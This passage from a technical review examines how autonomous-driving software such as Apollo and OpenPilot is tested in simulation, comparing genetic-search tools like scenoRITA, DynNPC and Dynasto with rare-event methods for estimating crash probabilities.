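COMMOTIONS would also become harder to compute. It evaluates each action for two cases, one where the other road user goes first and one where they go second. A driver who faces ten pedestrians would have to consider 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, unless the model treated some of the pedestrians as a group. The search would take longer too. It took about 6,000 simulations for the 100 individuals, or two days at 30 seconds per simulation. Two pedestrians drawn from the same 100 make 10,000 pairings if their positions differ. At the same rate of about 60 simulations per pairing, the search would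 take about 600,000 simulations, or nearly seven months. Even this estimate assumes that both pedestrians react to the same arrival time and that neither influences the other.

Occlusion is another gap. Someone at the back of a group may see the person in front but not the car, and the car's sensors may not detect them until the group parts. Wang, Ebel and colleagues' model approximates blocked views with a limit of two vehicles per lane, but it does not calculate what a pedestrian can see from a particular position. A crowd model would need to calculate this for every person, and the simulator would need to calculate what the car's sensors can detect.

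The hardest part is getting data on rare behaviour. If people do something dangerous once in 10,000 crossings, there is an 88% chance that it never occurs in an experiment with 1,280 interactions. People may also behave differently in virtual reality, where a car cannot hurt them. Wang notes that the models in the testing study were fitted to encounters without collisions, and suggests collecting larger real-world datasets that include crashes and near-crashes. For crowds, the data would have to show who was with whom, who could see the car and who moved first.

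## Evolving traffic around a full driving stack: scenoRITA and its successors

Testers can put many more road users into a scene if each one is simple. *SCENORITA* (Huai, Almanee and colleagues, 2023) surrounds Baidu's Apollo with 10 to 30 pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles. Each follows the shortest route from a start to a destination without reacting to anything. A genetic algorithm changes the starts, destinations and other properties from one generation of tests to the next.

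### Breeding traffic with a genetic algorithm

A genetic algorithm imitates natural selection by scoring a group of candidate scenarios with a fitness function, then making new ones by recombining the best and changing them at random. In a made-up example, the ego vehicle drives straight through a junction, and scenarios A and B each contain two other road users. The fitness function is the smallest distance between the ego vehicle and any other road user during the run, and lower values are better.

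| Scenario | First road user | Second road user | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Car, starts 60 m ahead, goes straight on, 5 m/s | Pedestrian, starts at the kerb after the junction, crosses, 1.4 m/s | 6 m |
| B | Van, starts beyond the junction, turns across the ego vehicle's path, 6 m/s | Cyclist, starts 20 m ahead, goes straight on, 4 m/s | 3 m |
| C | Car from A | Cyclist from B | 8 m |
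| D | Van from B | Pedestrian from A, now at 1.8 m/s | 0 m (collision) |

Crossover swaps the second road users of A and B, producing C and D. Mutation then raises the pedestrian's speed in D. The ego vehicle slows for the van, so it reaches the pedestrian at the worst moment. The program keeps D and B as parents for the next generation and discards A and C.

The collision in D needs both road users, and the algorithm found it because the van had already scored well in B. Crossover is less useful when neither road user is dangerous alone. In the earlier example of a pedestrian behind a parked van, a scenario with only the pedestrian or only the van would score badly, so the program would probably discard it before crossover could combine them.

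### Changing everything about a road user

In the example, crossover moves whole road users between scenarios. The earlier tool AV-Fuzzer works this way, and its vehicles always start from the same places. scenoRITA instead recombines the properties of two road users in the same scenario. Each road user has nine properties: an identification number, a start, a destination, a length, a width, a height, a speed, a type and whether it moves. A scenario with 30 road users therefore has 270 values.

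This can produce unrealistic values, such as a pedestrian who inherits a car's speed of 50 km/h. The program replaces such a value with a random one from the permitted range, which for a pedestrian is 4.5 to 10.5 km/h. It also uses route-finding methods like Apollo's own to make sure a path exists between each start and destination. Testers don't have to draw routes by hand, and the program can add or remove road users during the search.

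Five checks, based on the grading rules of Apollo's developers, decide whether a run contains a violation.

| Check | What counts as a violation | Distinct violations |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | Contact, unless the other road user hits the ego vehicle from behind or is on a lane boundary | 62 |
| Speeding | More than 8 km/h above the limit | 208 |
| Lane change | More than 5 seconds on the line between two lanes | 565 |
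| Acceleration | More than 4 m/s² | 71 |
| Braking | More than 4 m/s² | 240 |

Each of the five checks has its own fitness score, and the program favours road users that no other beats on all five. Only the collision score depends on the individual road user, through its distance from the ego vehicle. The other four measure the ego vehicle's speed, acceleration or lane changes, so every road user in the scenario gets the same value. If the ego vehicle brakes hard among 30 road users, these scores do not show which road user caused it.

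### 1,146 violations, and how to compare them

Huai and colleagues ran the search five times for 12 hours on each of four maps of Californian streets. It found 1,146 distinct violations, of which only 5% were collisions. In one collision, Apollo was driving at 8.3 metres per second behind a vehicle travelling at 3.3 metres per second, with 7 metres between them. Apollo's prediction module forecast that the vehicle would leave the road to the left, so the planner didn't slow down and Apollo hit the vehicle.

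The study compares this total with 7 violations for AV-Fuzzer and 37 for AutoFuzz, which uses a neural network to choose promising scenarios, but each of those tools could run on only one of the maps. On the San Francisco map, scenoRITA found 431 violations, about 62 times AV-Fuzzer's 7. Part of that difference is due to speed, since scenoRITA ran about 408 scenarios an hour and AV-Fuzzer ran 44. Per scenario, scenoRITA found roughly seven times as many violations.

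The comparison with AutoFuzz is weaker still. On the small Borregas Avenue map, scenoRITA found 305 violations in 60 hours, or 5.1 an hour. AutoFuzz could not run for more than an hour at a time and had only five hours in total, in which it found 7.4 an hour. Neither the totals nor the rates show which tool is better, because scenoRITA ran for far longer and new violations become rarer as a search continues.

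The speed comes from Apollo's built-in simulator, which can run several scenarios in parallel. On the smallest map, a 30-second scenario took 57 seconds including preparation and analysis, but a generation of 30 scenarios took about four minutes. The simulator gives Apollo the exact positions of all road users and moves the ego vehicle along its planned path, so the study did not test perception or control.

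A scene with 30 road users can be sparse on a large map. Huai and colleagues note that road users on such maps may travel far from the ego vehicle for many generations. Runs on the Sunnyvale map, which has 107 kilometres of lanes, averaged 1.2 distinct collisions, compared with 5.4 on Borregas Avenue, which has 3 kilometres.

### A grid that keeps the other vehicles close

*PAFOT* (Crespo-Rodriguez, Neelofar and Aleti, 2024) avoids this waste by describing every position relative to the ego vehicle. It uses a grid of nine cells, each one car long and one lane wide, with the ego vehicle in the middle cell. Another vehicle receives a list of instructions, each with a target cell and a speed. From the front-left cell, the other vehicle can move directly ahead of the ego vehicle or alongside it, but cannot jump to the opposite corner.

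Suppose each instruction offers two neighbouring cells and five speeds. A vehicle with five instructions then has 10⁵ = 100,000 possible plans, and two vehicles have 10 billion combinations. The grid removes the many plans in which the vehicles never meet, but each added vehicle still multiplies the number of remaining combinations. The grid also has only eight free cells, and the experiments used two vehicles to avoid crowding the area around the ego vehicle.

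PAFOT caused a collision in 3,981 of 4,945 runs, or 81%, compared with 56% for AV-Fuzzer and 25% for random driving. PAFOT also needed less simulated time per collision, averaging 21 seconds to AV-Fuzzer's 34. The grid therefore seems to create close encounters as intended.

It is much less clear how many of these encounters reveal faults. The controller under test was the CARLA simulator's built-in traffic manager, an easy target because randomly driven traffic collided with it in a quarter of runs. Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues count every collision, whoever caused it. When a scenario scores highly, their program also searches for similar ones, which it did 185 times, compared with 80 for AV-Fuzzer. These searches raise the count partly by producing variations on crashes the program has already found.

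### Excluding collisions that the other vehicles cause

Huai and colleagues examined a 12-hour AV-Fuzzer run with 190 collisions and blamed none of them on Apollo. In 69, another vehicle hit Apollo from behind, and in 121, another vehicle changed lanes recklessly. Their own check discards such collisions after the run. The check is rough, because it also discards collisions in which both vehicles move into the same lane and Apollo fails to notice the other one.

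*DYNNPC* (Lu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) aims to prevent unfair collisions while the simulation runs. Its genetic algorithm sets the weather, the traffic lights, the ego vehicle's task and each other vehicle's starting position, initial speed and driving strategy, but not the other vehicles' paths. During the run, each of these vehicles chooses from the manoeuvres that the rules allow, picking one that crosses the ego vehicle's expected path if there is one. The rules require it to obey red lights, signal before changing lanes and, by default, be at least 30 metres from the ego vehicle when starting a lane change.

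The strategy then determines the speed. Suppose a turning vehicle is 20 metres from the point where the paths cross, and the ego vehicle will occupy that point between 3 and 4 seconds from now. Ignoring vehicle length, the turning vehicle yields by driving slower than 5 metres per second and overtakes by driving faster than 6.7. The adversarial strategy chooses a speed in between, such as 5.7, so that both vehicles would reach the point at the same time unless the ego vehicle responds.

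The test ran all of Apollo 8.0's modules, including perception and control, on a straight road and at a crossroads, with up to four other vehicles and no pedestrians or cyclists. Lu and colleagues attributed 81% of DynNPC's violations on the straight road to Apollo, and 82% at the crossroads. For four earlier tools, the share ranged from 14% to 74%. AV-Fuzzer's was 15%, so they did attribute some of its violations to Apollo, though they tested a later version of Apollo and counted other violations as well as collisions.

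The 30-metre rule strongly affects these percentages. The table shows averages over the two roads for 12-hour runs. A pattern is a group of violations with the same type, similar manoeuvres and the same underlying fault.

| Minimum distance | Violations | Share attributed to Apollo | Distinct patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 405 | 35% | 7.0 |
| 30 m | 138 | 81% | 9.5 |
| 40 m | 83 | 95% | 5.5 |

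A tester can therefore ensure that the driving stack is at fault in almost every violation by keeping the other vehicles further away, but the search then finds fewer kinds of failure. The best distance presumably also depends on speed, since 30 metres is a long gap in a town but a short one on a motorway.

DynNPC found 20 failure patterns. For example, Apollo often ignored slow vehicles turning across its path. In another, two other vehicles collide and stop ahead. Apollo's perception module merges them into one large obstacle in the next lane and no longer detects the vehicle in Apollo's own lane, so Apollo hits it. This failure requires two other road users and a running perception module, so a search that uses only one adversary or gives Apollo exact positions would miss it.

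When Lu and colleagues replaced the genetic algorithm with random starting conditions, Apollo's share of the blame hardly changed, but the number of patterns fell from 11.8 to 5.8 per run on the straight road. The rules applied during the run keep the other vehicles' behaviour reasonable, and the genetic algorithm adds variety. Assigning blame was a matter of judgement, first made by a diagnosis tool based on a language model and then checked by the researchers with a second tool and by hand.

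### Searching for the start and the behaviour in turn

Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, published in March 2026, combine a learned adversary with a genetic search for starting conditions. They use one other vehicle on a two-lane motorway and begin by defining a valid failure. A collision is invalid if the adversary cut in or braked when it was too close, or accelerated into the ego vehicle from behind. When both vehicles can brake at 5 metres per second squared, the required gap in a lane is

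(v_f² − v_l²) / (2 × 5) + 0.2 v_f + 5 metres,

where *v_f* is the speed of the vehicle behind and *v_l* that of the one in front. The 0.2 is the ego vehicle's reaction time in seconds, and the 5 metres are a minimum gap. If the ego vehicle drives at 25 metres per second and the adversary cuts in at 20, the gap must be at least 22.5 + 5 + 5 = 32.5 metres.

When both vehicles drive at 25 m/s, Dynasto requires a gap of only 10 metres between them. The careful driver in UN Regulation 157 takes 1.15 seconds to judge a risk and start braking, and travels 29 metres in that time. A failure that Dynasto counts as valid may therefore be a collision that no human could have avoided. This definition suits a developer who expects software to react faster than people, but it is too lenient towards the adversary to be used to assign blame.

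The search first trains the adversary by reinforcement learning, with a bonus of 30 points for a valid failure and a penalty for an invalid one. It records the adversary's actions, such as changing lanes or slowing down, in every valid failure. A genetic algorithm then picks a recorded sequence and varies both vehicles' starting positions, lanes, target lanes, headings and speeds. The adversary repeats the recorded actions from these new starting conditions, while the ego vehicle responds to the new situation.

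With the same budget of 4,000 evaluations, Dynasto's two stages found 60 to 70% more valid failures than the learned adversary alone. Humeniuk and colleagues also tried evolving the starting conditions while the adversary was still learning. Keeping the stages separate found 11% more failures than this combined approach for one of the two controllers they tested, and about 78% more for the other. They attribute the difference to stability, as each stage changes only one part of the problem. But the adversary can no longer adapt in the second stage, so behaviour that would work only from an unfamiliar start may never appear.

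Rewarding the adversary only for valid failures mattered more than letting it react to the ego vehicle. An earlier learned adversary, which was rewarded for every collision, found fewer valid failures than a genetic algorithm that fixed all the adversary's actions in advance. Both controllers under test were small neural networks trained in a two-dimensional simulator, so gains of this size may not carry over to a full driving stack.

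### Why a search keeps finding the same failure

If a driving stack hits a pedestrian who starts to cross at 2.50 seconds, it will probably also hit one who starts at 2.51. A genetic algorithm produces more of these near-duplicates, because scenarios that cause failures become parents and their offspring resemble them. scenoRITA recorded 5,617 violations before it removed duplicates, about five for each one it kept.

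To remove duplicate violations, scenoRITA describes each violation with a few features. For a collision, these include the ego vehicle's location and speed, the side of the impact, and the type, size and speed of the other road user. The DBSCAN clustering algorithm then groups violations with similar features. Because location is a feature, a single software fault that appears at two junctions can count twice. Huai and colleagues also removed duplicates only within each run and then added up the five runs, so a fault that recurred in every run could count five times. The total of 1,146 violations is therefore not a count of distinct faults.

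Dynasto groups failures by what happened instead of where. It records each run as a sequence of events, such as "cut-in, braking, collision", and compares two runs by counting how many events it would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other. "Cut-in, collision" is one deletion away from that example. A second algorithm groups similar sequences, which reduced about 200 distinct failures per controller to around 12 types. A developer can realistically watch 12 videos, but two different faults that produce the same events can still end up in the same group.

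DynNPC discourages duplicate scenarios during the search, because removing them afterwards does not save simulation time. It rewards a new scenario if the ego vehicle behaves differently from before, and lowers a scenario's priority each time it uses that scenario. Scenarios with different parameters can still produce the same behaviour. Changing the size of a cyclist 200 metres away has no effect, while moving a pedestrian by half a second may determine whether the ego vehicle brakes. *DiCriTest* (2025) therefore looks for scenarios that differ in both parameters and behaviour. It identifies promising regions of the parameter space, then uses the observed behaviour to decide whether to make small changes to known critical scenarios or explore elsewhere. It tests decision-making software, not a full driving stack.

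### Covering the space without a full grid

Combinatorial coverage spreads tests out before any results are known. Its most common form, pairwise coverage, requires every combination of values for any two parameters to appear in at least one test. Four road users with three parameters each give 12 parameters, and with five values per parameter there are 244 million possible tests. But 12 parameters form only 66 pairs, each with 25 combinations of values, so there are 1,650 combinations to cover. Each test covers 66 of them, so a few dozen tests are enough.

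Even ten road users with 30 parameters need only a few dozen tests. But pairwise coverage does not guarantee finding failures that depend on three or more values. If a crash requires particular values for a van's position, a pedestrian's start time and the pedestrian's speed, a pairwise set may never combine them. Covering all triples would take at least 125 tests, and each parameter added to the combinations multiplies that minimum by five.

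Low-dispersion sampling applies to continuous parameters. Dispersion is the largest distance from any point in the space to the nearest test. Suppose a pedestrian can start to cross at any time between 0 and 4 seconds. Tests at 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5 seconds have a dispersion of 0.5 seconds, so at least one of them will trigger any fault that occurs throughout a window longer than 1 second. Four random tests might fall at 0.2, 0.4, 2.9 and 3.1 seconds, which leaves a gap of 2.5 seconds.

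The number of tests needed for this guarantee grows exponentially with the number of parameters. If 12 parameters each run from 0 to 1 and no point may be more than 0.1 from a test in any parameter, the guarantee takes 5¹² tests, again 244 million. With many road users, low-dispersion sampling can still give a genetic algorithm a well-spread starting population, but it leaves gaps too large to usefully rule out hidden faults.

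### When a surrogate model saves simulations

A surrogate model is a fast formula or neural network that predicts a simulation's score from its parameters. The Gaussian process used to search for each pedestrian's riskiest arrival time is an example. Suppose a tester has 10,500 candidate scenarios. Simulating them all at 57 seconds each would take about a week. In 16 hours, the tester could instead simulate 500, train a surrogate on the results, use it to rank the other 10,000, and simulate the 500 it predicts are most dangerous.

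Skipping simulations helps only if the surrogate's predictions are accurate. They tend to be accurate when there are few parameters and the score changes smoothly. The score changes abruptly when a driving stack brakes for one pedestrian but ignores an almost identical one, and a scenario that the surrogate wrongly ranks as safe is never simulated. scenoRITA's scenarios would also be hard to predict because their number of road users changes during the search, and most models need an input of fixed length.

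The surrogate must also predict violations that are the driving system's fault. AutoFuzz trains its neural network to predict whether a scenario will cause any new traffic violation, according to Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues. In the comparison by Lu and colleagues, AutoFuzz needed 26 minutes on the straight road for each violation attributed to Apollo, while DynNPC needed less than five without a surrogate. Most of the violations AutoFuzz found were the other vehicles' fault, so accurate predictions would mostly have led it to more violations of that kind.

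### Confirmed faults, remaining faults and their probability

The people best placed to say whether a violation reveals a fault are the developers of the software.

| Method | Software tested | Other road users | Confirmation by its developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| scenoRITA | Apollo 7.0, without perception or control | 10 to 30 of all types | Accepted one correction to a map |
| PAFOT | CARLA's built-in traffic manager | 2 vehicles | None reported |
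| DynNPC | Apollo 8.0, all modules | Up to 4 vehicles, or 8 in a separate CARLA test | None reported |
| Dynasto | Two small trained controllers | 1 vehicle | None reported |

The map error made Apollo stop indefinitely at certain places. Huai and colleagues say all 1,146 violations reveal bugs. They checked every collision by hand, but they do not report that Apollo's developers confirmed any of them. Developers may also disagree that a violation is a fault. For example, braking at more than 4 metres per second squared counts as a ride-comfort violation, but it may be the right response to a pedestrian.

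The number of failures found is not a measure of how many are left. A search may stop finding new failures because it has exhausted the scenarios its settings allow, while faults remain in the software. DynNPC found every failure pattern that the four earlier tools found, but this is weak evidence that few remain, because Lu and colleagues compared the tools on only two roads, and AV-Fuzzer on only one of them. The tests included at most four other vehicles and no pedestrians, so none of the tools could have found a fault that appears only when a pedestrian is present.

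A count also does not show how likely any failure is on the road, because a genetic algorithm concentrates on the most dangerous scenarios. PAFOT's collision rate of 81% therefore measures how well the search causes crashes. If DynNPC finds one pattern 50 times and another once, the first may be easier for the algorithm to reach, and the second could still cause more crashes in ordinary traffic.

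## Estimating a crash probability on a simulated motorway

To estimate a failure rate instead of counting violations, a tester needs to know how likely each kind of driving is. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) estimated these probabilities for motorway traffic by learning a range of human driving styles from recordings. They then surrounded an ego vehicle with five simulated cars and estimated how often it would come dangerously close to one of them.

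### Turning recordings into a range of drivers

The recordings come from NGSim, a US Department of Transportation collection of motorway videos. The simplest way to imitate the recorded drivers is to train a neural network to predict each driver's next action. But small errors soon take the simulated car into situations that the recordings do not contain, where the network's predictions are poor.

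O'Kelly and colleagues instead used generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains two networks against each other. The generator controls the simulated vehicle, and the discriminator takes a situation and an action and estimates the probability *D* that the pair came from the recordings of human driving. The generator's reward is −log(1 − *D*), which is 0.69 when *D* is 0.5 and 2.3 when *D* is 0.9. Because the generator is trained in simulation, it also learns to recover from its own errors.

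Each trained network has a single driving style, so the researchers trained an ensemble of networks to get a range of styles. They treated each network's weights as a point and fitted a multidimensional bell curve to the points. A draw from this curve gives the weights of a new driver who resembles the trained ones, and the curve serves as the base distribution for driver behaviour. Because there were fewer networks than weights, they had to assume that most pairs of weights have no direct relationship. It is also unclear how well the ensemble represents real differences between people, since networks can differ simply because their training runs went differently.

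The network's weights therefore become search parameters. Changing them changes how the driver responds in every situation. The search varies only the weights in the last layer, to limit their number. This layer takes input from 100 neurons and has four outputs: the centre and width of a bell curve for the throttle, and the same for the steering. Each output has one weight per neuron plus a constant, which gives 4 × 101 = 404 weights. The drawback is that a developer can't interpret them the way they can a walking speed or a following distance.

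Each of the six vehicles also has a starting speed, a heading and a position along and across its lane, which adds 24 parameters. An extra car adds only four, because all the simulated drivers in a run share 404 weights. This also means a run can't combine one reckless driver with four careful ones. Giving each driver separate weights would raise the number of weights from 404 to 2,020.

### What plain sampling costs

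Plain sampling draws drivers and starting conditions from the base distribution, runs *N* simulations and reports the share that turn out dangerous. Each run counts as 1 with probability *p* and as 0 otherwise, so its variance is p(1 − p). The average of *N* runs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). Dividing by *p* gives the relative error,

e = √((1 − p)/(Np)) ≈ 1/√(Np),

and solving for *N* gives

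N ≈ 1/(p × e²).

Estimating a crash probability of p = 10⁻⁶ with a relative error of 10% takes 1/(10⁻⁶ × 0.01) = 10⁸ runs. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the same rule for engineering models in general. A driving stack that fails a tenth as often needs ten times as many runs.

### Importance sampling and the cross-entropy method

Importance sampling replaces the base distribution *p₀* with a more dangerous one, *q*, and gives each run *x* the weight p₀(x)/q(x). The estimate is

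p̂ = (1/N) × the sum of p₀(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) over all dangerous runs.

Suppose one driver in 1,000 cuts in very closely and the ego vehicle crashes in 20% of these cases, so *p* is 0.0002. A plain simulation of 1,000 runs would probably contain no crashes. If half the drivers cut in this closely under *q*, 1,000 runs produce about 100 crashes, each with a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The estimate is 100 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0002, which matches *p*.

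The ideal *q* would draw only dangerous runs, in proportion to their probability under *p₀*. As Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, point out, every weight would then equal *p*, so a single run would give the exact answer. But constructing this distribution requires knowing *p* already. The cross-entropy method approximates it in rounds:

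1. Draw drivers and starting conditions from the current *q*, which at first is the base distribution, and simulate them. In their fastest experiment, O'Kelly and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations per round.
2. Keep the most dangerous 1%, or 50 runs. Early on, these may be only mildly dangerous.
3. Weight each of these runs by p₀(x)/q(x), so that behaviour which *q* already favours does not count extra.
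4. Move *q* most of the way towards the weighted average of these runs. If a network weight has a mean of 0.200 under *q* and averages 0.205 in the dangerous runs, a step of 80% moves the mean to 0.204.
5. Repeat. The runs in the most dangerous 1% become more dangerous from round to round.
6. Choose the *q* with the most dangerous top 1%, draw a fresh set of runs from it and calculate the estimate.

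O'Kelly and colleagues kept the mean of each network weight within 0.01 of its original value. This keeps the drivers reasonably human-like and the calculation numerically stable, but it also limits how dangerous the traffic can become. In the learned distribution, the other cars boxed in the ego vehicle, and those behind it started 20% faster. The drivers also changed lanes and braked hard more often.

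### Results with five other cars

The test covered two driving policies on a 2-kilometre stretch of the I-80 motorway in California. One used laser-scanner data, and the other used an end-to-end network to steer from camera images but still controlled the throttle from laser data. A run counted as dangerous if the time-to-collision fell below a threshold. O'Kelly and colleagues measured this time from the centre of the ego vehicle to the edge of the other car, so it is still above zero when the vehicles touch.

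The paper's main result is that the cross-entropy method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling. The table gives each method's estimate of dangerous runs per 100,000, with its standard error. The last column shows the gain in precision as the variance of plain sampling divided by that of importance sampling, calculated from the standard errors. Each method used 100,000 runs for the laser policy and 50,000 for the camera policy.

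| Policy and threshold | Plain sampling | Importance sampling | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser, 0.14 s | 2.0 ± 1.4 | 2.0 ± 0.9 | 2.5 |
| Laser, 0.15 s | 10.0 ± 3.2 | 6.6 ± 1.5 | 4.4 |
| Laser, 0.19 s | 132 ± 12 | 108 ± 10 | 1.5 |
| Laser, 0.20 s | 185 ± 14 | 164 ± 14 | 0.9 |
| Camera, 0.22 s | 11.3 ± 4.6 | 5.9 ± 1.8 | 6.4 |
| Camera, 0.23 s | 20.6 ± 6.2 | 13.0 ± 2.9 | 4.5 |
| Camera, 0.24 s | 43.2 ± 9.0 | 19.0 ± 3.1 | 8.2 |
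| Camera, 0.25 s | 67.5 ± 11.3 | 45.2 ± 13.5 | 0.7 |

A variance ratio of 4.4 means that plain sampling would need 4.4 times as many runs for the same precision. But this ratio excludes the runs used to learn *q*. For the laser policy, learning took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs, or 500,000 in total. With these included, the method used six times as many runs as plain sampling, which outweighs the savings in all four laser rows. For the camera policy, learning took only 20,000 runs, so the method saved computing time at three of the four thresholds. Saving time also matters more for the camera policy, because simulations with camera images ran about 15 times slower.

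The importance-sampling estimate is lower than the plain one in seven rows and about the same in the eighth. For the laser policy, O'Kelly and colleagues also ran 1.3 million plain simulations as a check. At the 0.19-second threshold, these gave an estimate of 133 ± 3, about two and a half standard errors above the importance-sampling estimate of 108 ± 10. The rows for each policy overlap, so they are not independent evidence, but uneven weights typically produce estimates that are too low.

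None of these figures is strictly a crash probability. In the sample videos published with the study, one crash has a minimum time-to-collision of 0.56 seconds, while a run without a crash reaches 0.23 seconds. Minimum time-to-collision is also lower in sideswipes than in front or rear collisions, so a low threshold captures sideswipes more readily.

### Why many road users break the weights

Suppose a parameter has no effect on the outcome and follows a standard bell curve under the base distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If *q* shifts its mean by *s*, a run with the value *x* has the weight

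w = exp(−sx + s²/2).

The average weight is still 1, but the average squared weight, called the second moment, grows to exp(s²). Dividing the number of runs by the second moment gives the effective sample size, roughly the number of equally weighted runs that would be as informative. A shift of s = 0.5 gives a second moment of exp(0.25) = 1.28. The weights of independent parameters multiply, so their second moments do too.

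| Irrelevant parameters, each shifted by 0.5 | Second moment | Effective share of the runs | Out of 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 78% | 78,000 |
| 10 | 12.2 | 8% | 8,200 |
| 50 | 268,000 | about 4 in a million | less than one |

Ten road users with five parameters each have 50 parameters, and a particular crash may depend on only three or four. Shifting those few produces more crashes, but shifting any of the others only adds noise. With 50 irrelevant shifts, a typical weight is about 0.002, and the average reaches 1 only with a few enormous weights that probably never occur in the sample. The estimate is then usually too low, and its standard error looks small because the tester calculates it from the weights that did occur.

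The cross-entropy method shifts irrelevant parameters by chance. If a parameter follows a standard bell curve, its average over 50 runs typically misses zero by 1/√50 = 0.14. If all 404 network weights shifted by that much, the effective sample would be about 0.03% of the runs. To keep the effective sample at half the runs, each shift would have to stay below about 0.04 standard deviations. This is why O'Kelly and colleagues needed such tight limits. They left methods that scale better with the number of parameters to future work.

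Sarkar and Czarnecki avoided the problem by describing a cut-in with just two numbers, the other car's speed and the gap it leaves. Their sampler chooses among eight driver types, such as one who wants to get ahead and cares little about distance. It was about 10,000 times as fast as plain sampling and 33% faster than the cross-entropy method. This speedup also depends on how rare the event is, so we can't compare it directly with the 2- to 20-fold speedup on the motorway. In dense traffic, a tester can similarly restrict the shift to the few vehicles critical at a given moment.

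### Testing a commercial driver-assistance system

In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019) applied the approach to OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system from Comma AI that had by then driven more than 10 million miles on public roads. They again used five other cars that shared one set of 404 weights, and added weather, for a total of 426 parameters. Because importance weights are unstable with so many parameters, they replaced the cross-entropy method with adaptive multilevel splitting.

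This method splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. Suppose one run in ten has a time-to-collision below 3 seconds, one in ten of those falls below 1.5 seconds, and two further steps of one in ten lead down to 0.1 seconds. The probability of a run falling below 0.1 seconds is then 0.1⁴ = 10⁻⁴. The program starts with a few hundred runs from the base distribution, discards the safest and replaces them with copies of the others. It then makes small random changes to the copies. It accepts a change only if the run stays below the current threshold, and does so at a rate that preserves the base distribution. When enough runs are more dangerous, it lowers the threshold and repeats these steps.

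The program estimates the crash probability p by multiplying the shares of runs that pass each threshold, so it needs no likelihood weights. Its relative variance grows with log(1/p), whereas that of plain sampling grows with 1/p. Going from p = 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ therefore raises the program's relative variance by half and that of plain sampling a hundredfold. However, the program can miss a type of failure if none of its starting runs leads towards it.

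In tests on OpenPilot, splitting had as little as a tenth of the variance of plain sampling with the same number of runs when events were rarer than about one in 1,000. Plain sampling was better for more common events. Norden and colleagues then trained a neural network on the dangerous runs and used it as the distribution *q* for importance sampling. The variance was about 100 times lower than with plain sampling, even though they gave plain sampling extra runs to match the computation used for splitting.

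The time-to-collision fell below 0.1 seconds in about one of 10,000 runs. Each run covers 200 metres, at 20 metres per second for 10 seconds, so this is about one dangerous event every 1,250 miles. Many of these events happened in rain or when low sun blinded the camera. In one, the vision system correctly gave a high uncertainty for the position of the car ahead, but the planner used the average of the possible positions. That average had jumped forward, so the vehicle accelerated into the car. Neither module failed completely, so separate tests of each would probably have missed the fault.

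The figure of 1,250 miles depends on conditions that Norden and colleagues chose. Their formula for clouds and rain produces rain in 42% of runs, far more often than on most real roads. CARLA had no radar model, although most cars with OpenPilot use radar to detect vehicles ahead. The test also left out the human driver who is supposed to supervise the system. The estimate is more useful for comparing two versions of the software under the same conditions than for predicting crashes in real traffic.

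### Later methods for rare events

Splitting uses hard thresholds, which work poorly if the dangerous region has an awkward shape. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replaced the thresholds with a gradual penalty. If *f(x)* is the safety score of a run and γ is the failure threshold, each safe run has its probability multiplied by

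exp(−β × (f(x) − γ)).

At β = 0 this is the base distribution. As β grows, safe runs become rarer until almost only failures remain. At each stage, the method uses the slope of *f* to move runs towards failure, and a neural network reshapes neighbouring distributions so that they overlap more. Greater overlap lets the method estimate the ratio between successive stages more accurately. The product of these ratios gives the failure probability.

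The table shows the mean squared relative error over ten trials. A value of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 10%, and 1 to an error of 100%.

| Test | Parameters | Plain sampling | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket landing in gusts, first design | 100 | 1.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Racing game, first driver | 24 | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.23 |
| Racing game, second driver | 24 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.12 |

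The two racing drivers had almost the same average score, but the first failed about 2.6 times as often as the second, so an average is a poor guide to rare failures. The rocket result shows that 100 parameters need not be a problem. But gusts do not react to the rocket, and the racing game varied only the shape of the track, so neither test involved other road users.

More recent methods avoid relying on a single fixed sampling distribution. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* makes the distribution depend on the current situation. For example, the sampler pushes a pendulum further in whichever direction it is leaning, which a fixed shift can't do. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines several sampling distributions, so that failures with different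 causes need not share one. Its estimates were accurate for probabilities between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁵.

*A new gradient-free active subspace estimation method with application to rare event* (2026) handles irrelevant parameters by looking for the few combinations of parameters that affect the result. This would help if a crash always depended on the same combinations, but in traffic they may change from run to run because a different car may matter each time. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) adds error bounds that hold for a limited number of runs, whereas the usual standard error is reliable only for large enough samples.

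Diffusion models can also handle many parameters. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024), which introduced DiFS, reports tests with up to 1,200 parameters. Because DiFS is designed to generate examples of failures, the share of its runs that crash is not a failure rate. For the truck planner that Warner and colleagues tested, the best evidence on the failure rate is still their 2,000 plain runs without a crash. Those runs show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.15% under the assumed sensor errors.

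### Errors in the base distribution

Every weight is proportional to *p₀*, so if the base distribution makes the dangerous behaviour ten times too rare, the weights and the estimate are ten times too small. The standard error shrinks by the same factor, so the mistake can't be detected from the result. Sinha and colleagues assume that the base distribution is known and warn that a wrong one can lead to overconfidence in the system.

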